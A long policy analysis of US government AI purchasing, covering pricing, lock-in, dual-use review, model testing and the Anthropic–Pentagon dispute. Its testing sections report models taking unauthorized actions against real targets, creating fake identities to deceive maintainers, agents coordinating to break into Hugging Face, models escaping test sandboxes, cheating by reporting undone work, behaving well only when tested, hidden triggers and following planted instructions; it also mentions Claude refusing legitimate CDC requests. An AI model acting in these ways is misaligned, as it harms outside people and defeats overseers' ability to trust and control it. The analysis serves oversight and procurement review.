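The pricing problem is clearest in OneGov, which GSA has used since April 2025 to negotiate technology deals for the whole federal government. Before then, agencies often negotiated separately for the same software and paid different prices. The chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare called the decision to use OneGov a "no-brainer" in FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

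The first AI offers were almost free. xAI undercut its rivals by pricing its Grok models at 42 cents, according to ProPublica. The table shows what has happened to the three best-known offers.

| Product | Introductory price | End of that price | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token prices until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency for a year | End of October 2026, after an extension | 40% off token prices |
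| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | No new terms announced; a reseller's terms call for renewal at a price per user |

OpenAI has also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that Google has extended its deal a second time.

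An agency that pays $1 no matter how much its staff use a product has little financial reason to limit or even measure that use. Staff get used to the product and build it into their work. When the introductory price ends, the agency starts paying for every token the model reads or writes. A long document then costs more than a short question, and an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps can cost much more than either.

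A few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of an AI bill, an analyst at the research firm Forrester wrote in an August blog post, as FedScoop reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency pays $5 per million tokens after its discount. If 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, at 2,000 tokens per request, the agency uses 40 million tokens a day. That costs $200 a day, or $50,000 over 250 working days. If 50 of those employees also run agents that use 10 million tokens a day each, the agents add $625,000 a year, more than 12 times the cost of everyone's ordinary requests.

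The discounts do not remove this uncertainty. A 50% discount on tokens halves the bill for a given amount of use but doesn't limit use. A percentage discount also doesn't protect the agency from increases in the developer's list price unless the contract sets a maximum price.

At a conference in November 2026, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted that federal use of AI could slow over the following eight to ten months as the introductory deals ended, ExecutiveGov reports. Some companies already limit how many tokens their employees can use each day, and Thomas said the same change was now reaching the government. His forecast is an informed one, but GAO has not published an audit that supports it. Slower use would not necessarily be a failure, since some of what staff did with an almost free product may not have been worth paying for.

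Agencies will struggle to tell which uses are worth the money. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, called calculating the return on investment "the big issue that we're facing" in FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. GSA has begun charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of use for USAi, its platform for trying out several developers' models, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

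A former DOD official proposes paying for results, arguing in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that token pricing rewards vendors for longer answers and extra steps, whether or not they help. DOD started a pilot in September that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate. Paying this way could work for a task with a clear result, such as processing invoices. It would be much harder for a general office assistant, because the agency would first have to measure the benefit that Whitman says GSA can't yet calculate.

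Even the savings so far are uncertain. GSA puts OneGov's savings from AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but announced the figure without stating what the government would otherwise have paid. Suppose an agency gave 1,000 people a product for $1 that normally costs $200 per user. It could claim to have saved almost $200,000, but if it would otherwise have bought only 100 licences, it saved about $20,000. GSA's inspector general planned to examine whether OneGov measures its savings accurately, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

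### Do near-free offers trap the buyer?

Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI to government, protested against the $1 ChatGPT offer in August 2025. It argued that the price was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked vendor lock-in and would hinder future competition.

GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the protest that December without deciding any of those points. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in its existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller. GAO reviews how agencies award contracts, but generally not how they manage them afterwards. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond the original contract, but Ask Sage could not use that exception because the company was only one of Carahsoft's suppliers. GAO dismissed a similar protest against the $1 Claude offer on the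 same day.

The offers probably put small companies at a disadvantage, since few of them could afford to give away a year of service. The effect on competition among the large developers is less clear. Because several products cost almost nothing, an agency could try more than one before committing itself, which GSA says was the purpose of the deals. A GSA official told FedScoop that some agencies also used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, but acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase".

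Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, argues that agencies lose bargaining power as their staff come to depend on a product. Federal purchasing rules include a warning about vendors that bid below cost to win a contract and recover the money later. Tillipman thinks people stay with a product mainly out of habit, because they dislike moving their projects to a new system, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. MeriTalk reports that GSA has lengthened some newer OneGov deals to 18 months, which postpones the price rise but also gives staff more time to get used to the products.

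In *The coming AI reckoning*, Garland (2026) emphasizes the technical obstacles to changing suppliers. An agency can move its documents to another supplier, but not a model it has adapted on one company's platform or the agents it has built there. The introductory deals generally covered the chat product and left out the programming interface, which would have let agencies build tools that worked with several developers' models. Garland, a procurement lawyer, also doubts that agencies can write good contract terms on moving between AI platforms, because nobody has yet defined what such a move would involve. If Garland is right, M-25-22's protections against lock-in will be hard to apply to the most customized systems.

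Garland warns that a $1 deal could grow into something like VA's Microsoft contract, which costs $930 million a year. That contract shows how much a government can end up paying an established supplier, but it covers Microsoft software across the whole department, so it is a poor guide to the future price of a chatbot.

A free security upgrade that Microsoft offered federal agencies in the early 2020s is a closer precedent. According to ProPublica, DOD had resisted buying the upgrade because of its cost, but it and many civilian agencies began paying once the free trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the offer got the government "hooked". Microsoft has said its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

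The first renewals of the AI deals look milder. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order or platform fee, which suggests it still expects to compete for the government's business. But the new prices have been in force for only about two months. The number of agencies that switch suppliers over the next year or two, and what switching costs them, would be better evidence. Agencies can make switching easier by keeping their instructions, documents and test questions outside the vendor's platform, and by regularly running the same tests on a rival model.

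### Britain's audits

British auditors have focused on whether departments are ready to use AI. The National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and 87 replied. Of these, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% named a lack of skills as a barrier.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee followed this up in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). It reported that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, which makes it harder to supply AI with good data. Departments had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools by January 2025. The committee found no systematic way of collecting what departments learned from pilots, and GAO found almost the same failing in the US a year later. The committee also worried about the dominance of a few large technology suppliers.

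These findings suggest that the problems are not unique to American purchasing law. But the British work covers all kinds of AI across government and, unlike GAO's, does not follow individual contracts, so it can't show whether British departments also lose data rights or accept terms that rule out testing.

### What the auditors did not ask

GAO's study examined how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they face and whether they are prepared to share what they learn. It was not designed to compare each product's results with its cost. GAO thought it was too soon to tell which buying approaches would best meet agencies' needs or which government-wide initiatives would bring the best return. So even within efficiency review, the evidence is better on economy than on effectiveness.

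GAO also took the agencies' aims as given. VA officials described trouble choosing a vendor for software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. GAO did not examine whether AI should influence those decisions or what a veteran could do about a mistake. It also reported Maven's move to clearer requirements and performance measures. Those would help DOD get the software it asked for, but someone else would have to decide how far commanders should rely on it to find targets.

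The work on OneGov has a similar gap. GSA counts savings and the number of people with access, and its inspector general planned to check the savings. Neither figure measures whether a model bought for office work could also hack into computers. The Army rejected the targeting software for the XM-30 at $300,000 per vehicle and is still looking for a cheaper licence. GAO's account covers the price but not how much of the targeting the software should do.

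## How should dual-use capabilities be reviewed before a government buys or funds them?

A capability is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones. When the Army turned down the software licence for its XM-30 vehicles, it knew that the software was for targeting. The buyer of a general-purpose model may not know about its harmful abilities, because they come in the same product as the useful ones and the purchase request doesn't have to mention them.

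Governments usually control dual-use equipment by listing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares Washington's new approach to AI with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member countries control exports of items such as sensors, lasers and avionics. Officials can set a power limit for lasers, and inspectors can measure whether a laser exceeds it. Nobody can write a similar limit that allows a model to repair software but not break into it, because both tasks depend on finding the flaw. Surveillance is even harder to separate from ordinary uses. A model that summarises long case files for a social worker can also summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service, and no test would find a separate surveillance ability to remove.

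Developers limit harmful use mainly by training models to refuse some requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A developer can loosen both for a particular customer. Reviewers who test the public version may therefore learn little about the version a defence ministry receives.

Three existing kinds of review deal with parts of this problem, but none was designed for buying AI. They are tests of AI models before release, reviews of new weapons, and reviews of funding for dangerous biological research.

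### Testing models before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that this must not be interpreted as a compulsory licence. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*).

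Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed leading companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

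Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that neither condition is clearly defined. Officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to buyers, who will get something similar, but leaves little time to fix a serious problem. The public can't tell how many models the government has tested, or whether a test has ever changed a release.

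A developer can avoid the review by not volunteering. It can also avoid it by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria may be too narrow or the 30 days too short. But developers may be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in the same month as the order, and a company that has seen the government restrict a rival has good reason to cooperate.

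The NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. Those centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but several depend on DOD, so they would be better placed to challenge a developer than to challenge DOD's wish to buy a model.

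For a purchasing agency, the order's biggest weakness is that it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention the officials who buy AI. The order also directs agencies to make it easier for federal, state and local bodies to use covered frontier models for cyber defence. A department could therefore buy a model for routine work without learning that the NSA had put it above the threshold. Someone with a security clearance should be able to tell the department's reviewers the result. The reviewers don't need the classified test questions.

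### The testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, looks at a wider range of dangers. In May 2026, leading US developers agreed to submit models to a CAISI-led group of agencies that tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The government did not disclose the terms. Under the June order, the Commerce Department is only consulted on the framework, so CAISI has less authority than the NSA despite its broader civilian remit.

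The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to stop a release or a purchase either, but it publishes much of what it finds. During its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintained real software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

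An ordinary customer would not normally use the models in that condition, so the result doesn't predict how often an office assistant would behave this way. It is more relevant to a security agency that plans to run a model with fewer safeguards. The tests also put outsiders at risk, so a government that wants to test dangerous abilities has to pay for secure places to do it.

Private auditors may eventually produce more evidence. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A government customer could make the accord more useful by requiring the auditor's report as a condition of the contract.

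### Reviewing weapons

Unlike release testing, a weapons review requires someone to approve the weapon. The Department of Defense (DOD) first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials responsible for policy, technology and military operations must approve most such weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before use. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, in which case DOD must tell Congress.

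Approving a weapon once at the start of a project and again when it is ready is a good model for AI, because officials know much more by the second approval. A buyer could approve a trial first and wait for its results before approving wider use.

The directive's scope is less helpful because it excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It would not cover an AI agent that breaks into networks, and it might not cover software that recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DOD should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover more of the AI that matters, but it would also make the definition harder to apply, since maps, weather forecasts and translated documents all help commanders choose targets.

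DOD has disclosed little about how the review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive began, a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DOD may not have been developing any weapon that met the definition, or project teams may have stayed outside the definition by having a person approve each strike, even if that person had only seconds to decide. The public record does not show which explanation is right. In 2023 a DOD expert said that the review process had started but that the details were classified.

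The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered DOD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and there is no public sign that DOD has issued the new version. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what DOD would do if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force.

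Other DOD documents suggest where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine the military approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that DOD's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun or a radio jammer, but it is much less likely to be enough for a system whose choice of target depends on a model that the lawyers have never seen tested.

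GAO's latest evidence suggests that DOD also lacks the staff to follow its own guidance. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of DOD's more than 300 AI projects about the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are separate from Directive 3000.09. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its 10 posts, which is too few people to examine 300 projects closely. The 10 projects surveyed are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

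### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK, Germany and Canada are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but DOD rules require a legal review of new weapons.

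Because the review covers "acquisition", a state can't skip it by buying a finished weapon from someone else. "Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon" and could cover a model that changes how an army selects its targets, although governments disagree about how far the phrase extends. If a defence ministry buys a chatbot for office work and an army unit later adapts it for targeting, the lawyers should look at it again when the army adopts the new method.

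Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine only whether using a new weapon would be lawful. A lawful weapon can still be too unreliable to buy or too likely to start a war. Each state also reviews its own weapons, and the protocol does not require it to publish the result. An Article 36 review is therefore a minimum for military AI, and a government that relied on it alone would skip most of the policy review.

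### Reviewing dangerous biological research

Biological research is the closest parallel to public funding of AI, because reviewers must judge work before anyone knows the results. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy with two levels of risk. Category 1 covered work on certain pathogens and toxins that could produce outcomes listed in the policy, such as resistance to treatment. Category 2 covered work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic.

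Researchers first assessed their own proposals, and a committee at their institution checked the assessment. The funding agency then had to approve a plan to reduce the risk. Category 2 projects also went to the department above the agency before they could receive money. If an experiment later produced a result that moved it into either category, the researcher had to report it and go through the review.

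On 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that told the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or easier to spread, until the new policy was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In July, *Science* reported that the National Institutes of Health, the largest US funder of medical research, had suspended dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. In the meantime, researchers faced severe penalties under a definition that the government had not yet worked out in detail. A government that replaces its AI rules should keep the old ones in force until the new ones are usable.

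It was hard to decide what counted as dangerous even before the 2024 policy. Under an earlier framework, funders referred a project to the health department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create a more dangerous pathogen. GAO found in 2023 that the framework did not define this phrase, so a project could escape review if its funder expected a harmless result. A company that builds an AI agent with a public grant could make a similarly optimistic forecast about its product. The framework for testing AI models also contains undefined terms, whose meaning could also be disputed.

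Funding reviews also have limited reach because they work by withholding public money, and frontier developers raise most of their money from investors. A condition on a research grant could shape what a university or nonprofit builds, but it would have little effect on a company that can do without the grant.

### What a buyer could copy

| Review | Levels of risk | Who approves | What starts it | How a project can avoid it |
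|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Above or below a secret cyber threshold | The NSA's director sets the level; nobody has to approve release | A developer volunteers a model | Not volunteering, or publishing the weights |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exempt systems and those that need senior review | Senior DOD officials, twice | A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself | Keeping a token human approval, or calling the software decision support |
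| Article 36 | None | The state's own reviewers | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Treating the software as something else |
| 2024 biology policy | Two categories | The institution and the funder, plus the department for the higher category | A listed agent or pathogen, and an expected result | Predicting a harmless result, or using private money |

In each case, someone who wants the project to go ahead supplies much of the information that determines how closely it is reviewed. A government buying AI should therefore have an official outside the purchasing unit assign the risk level, based on the harm the tool could do in the wrong hands. Cyber tools should not be exempt. The flaw-finding agent would belong at the highest level even if its buyer wanted it only for defence.

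At that level, a named senior official should approve the purchase before anyone signs the contract. The approval should list the users and the permitted uses, and be based on tests of the version the government will receive. A new use or a major update should restart the review, as a new result does in biology.

The main objection to these reviews is that they take too long. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and a separate review in every department could easily take longer than a model stays current. Departments could save much of that time by sharing test results. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, once one military service has cleared a component or a use, others facing the same threat must use its documents to speed up their own approvals. The same could work for AI, provided that each department still makes its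 own decision, because a model that is safe enough to check the tax authority's code may not be safe enough to search a foreign network.

### What tests can show

Tests of dangerous abilities are better at proving that an ability exists than that it doesn't. Suppose a model succeeds in breaking into a certain kind of system once in every 200 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 independent attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. Better instructions or additional tools could raise the success rate further. When an evaluator reports not finding an ability, a buyer should therefore consider how hard the evaluator tried.

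Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they can do together. Nolan describes OpenAI researchers' account of how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had been struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then shared partial attack methods and divided up the work. A department that plans to run several agents together should test them that way.

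Evidence about how a model behaves is weaker still. Nolan reports that when the UK institute disclosed the 19 unauthorized actions, its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. Until someone can explain this behavior, a buyer can't be sure which safeguards would prevent it.

If a supplier argues that its model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, a buyer can rely on that argument only until a more capable version replaces the model. A purchasing official who reads only the public safety report could also be too confident if the supplier left out its most worrying examples. Governments buy enough AI to ask for a fuller report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

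If a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Tests should therefore include tasks that look like the agency's ordinary work, and the agency should keep checking a sample of the model's real work after the purchase.

Tests can also do damage by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had reached the internet from the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta disclosed a similar breach that followed an outside testing company's mistake in setting up the test. An agency that tests a model itself should first confirm that the test environment is cut off from the internet.

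Even with these limits, tests can reveal differences between models that a supplier's reputation does not. Suppose an agency tests two models from the same supplier and finds that the more expensive one cheats on 5% of tasks, for instance by reporting work it has not done, while the cheaper one cheats on 40%.

If those rates held in daily work and the agency gave its agents 10,000 tasks a month, switching to the cheaper model would raise the number of tasks with cheating from 500 to 4,000. The real numbers would probably be different, because test tasks never match an agency's work exactly. But models from the same company can behave differently, so a government should approve individual models rather than a supplier's whole range. A contract that lets the supplier substitute a cheaper model without asking would undo the benefit of testing.

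### Checking where a model comes from

Some governments exclude products because of who made them, regardless of test results. The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires DOD to remove models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of them in DOD work, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

A model's origin matters because testing may miss some risks. Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and an evaluator might never find that trigger. Excluding models by origin is also faster than thoroughly testing every new one.

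The opposing argument is about cost and control. Nolan notes that open-weight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI come close to the best American ones. Buyers can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, usually without paying the developer for each use. If they cut those machines off from the internet, the developer can't see their data, change the model or switch it off. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or secretly alter the AI they depend on. A downloaded model meets that condition better than one an American company runs on its own servers, although it could still contain a hidden flaw from the start.

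A low price is not enough reason to choose a model either. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that one US model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance. It also found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in their work. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. But a weakness like that would be a good reason to reject a model from any country, and the testing incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta show that American models can also behave badly.

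The rule should depend on how the model is obtained and used. Sending government data to a service in China is an obvious risk, and banning the service does little harm when so many alternatives exist. A downloaded model that a university uses offline to study public documents is much less dangerous, and banning it would mostly raise costs. For critical infrastructure or military systems, where a hidden trigger could do great damage, excluding a model is reasonable even without proof that it contains one.

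These rules will fail if the buyer doesn't know which model it is getting. Anyone can build a product on an open-weight model, so an agency could unknowingly buy a Chinese model from a US vendor. The pre-release testing framework would not help, since it appears to leave out open-weight models. Contracts should require vendors to name the underlying model and to get the agency's permission before replacing it.

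## Who should set the limits on how purchased AI is used?

A contract for a general-purpose model makes policy whenever it states what the buyer may do with the model, and the public may never see those terms. If a licence forbids a police force to identify protesters from video, officers who want to do so must renegotiate or find another product, even if no law prohibits it. If the licence instead allows "any lawful use", the only limits are the ones legislators have already enacted, and the force's own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret them.

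### The dispute over Claude

DOD began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, in March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. According to the largely undisputed chronology in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, DOD gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and signed the July 2025 agreement, and it did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time.

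The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DOD's generative AI platform. DOD wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand a general rule without a vote in Congress. His memorandum told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every DOD contract for AI services.

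Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the DOD under secretary who led the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A past operation was also weakening trust between the company and DOD. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a mission overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the mission as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a challenge to the military's use of the product. Amodei told DOD that the company had no objection, and the record does not show what the executive was worried about.

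On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, DOD would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave DOD and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the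 two sides were "very close".

Other suppliers took the work. OpenAI announced a deal with DOD within hours of its break with Anthropic, and by May DOD had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If officials followed Hegseth's memorandum, those contracts contain the term Anthropic rejected. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was describing a rival's contract.

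The government never broke with Anthropic completely. In April officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. In November Michael told CNBC that DOD was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but RedState's account of the appeals ruling lists it among the uses Anthropic had permitted. When officials and suppliers describe the same terms so differently, publishing the terms would be an easy improvement.

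### Two courts and two statutes

DOD designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to two lawsuits and opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotaging, maliciously adding a function to or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding a function to, extracting data from or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
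| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Result | District court in California struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also ruled that a company enforcing contract terms in good faith was not an adversary under Section 3252. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had abandoned its claim that the company could access deployed models.

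Lin found that this fear rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected at a hearing, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Governments therefore have a practical reason, as well as a constitutional one, to hear the supplier first. A technical reviewer could have checked the claim in a few days.

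The appeals court saw the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that Anthropic was "manipulating" how the product worked by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions did not matter under Section 4713. The majority also found that DOD had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It accepted that DOD could make a "clean break" instead of examining Claude's uses system by system, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

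A supplier may have no access to a model that DOD is already running and still decide, while training the next one, what that model will refuse to do. Both courts can therefore be right about Anthropic's ability to enforce its limits, although they seem to contradict each other. Lin found that the usage policy was only a contractual promise, and that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what DOD asked it to do. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

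How serious that risk is depends on testing. DOD and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before DOD approves it for operations, so they have a good chance of finding a refusal that occurs often. They could miss one that occurs only in an unusual situation, which might be when a commander most needs an answer. The California order describes one real incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

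Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote Section 4713 to deal with hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat. National Law Review adds that an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also "deny" the government a service, and so count as a supply-chain risk. DOD hasn't used the statute that way, but the possibility gives it strong leverage in any negotiation over terms.

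Together, the rulings leave DOD free to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in DOD work. The government can't enforce the wider ban on other agencies or prohibit contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The surviving exclusion still covers far more than surveillance and weapons. Contractors are unsure, for instance, whether it covers a personnel system that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a defence contract.

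Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

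### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The administration wrote the lesson it drew from the dispute into NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which sets policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. Its four "pillars" are adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial products, ensuring that they are reliable and controllable, and holding commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects these pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

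Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that a mission depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause alone is weak protection if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier can still switch it off. Having a second supplier limits the damage if the first fails, and NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors.

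It is less clear whether a trained refusal counts as "preventing use", though it might under the appeals court's reasoning on Section 4713. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so agencies that read the phrase literally could exclude nearly every commercial model. A more workable reading would require suppliers to disclose what their models are trained to refuse, and let the agency decide before deployment which refusals it can accept.

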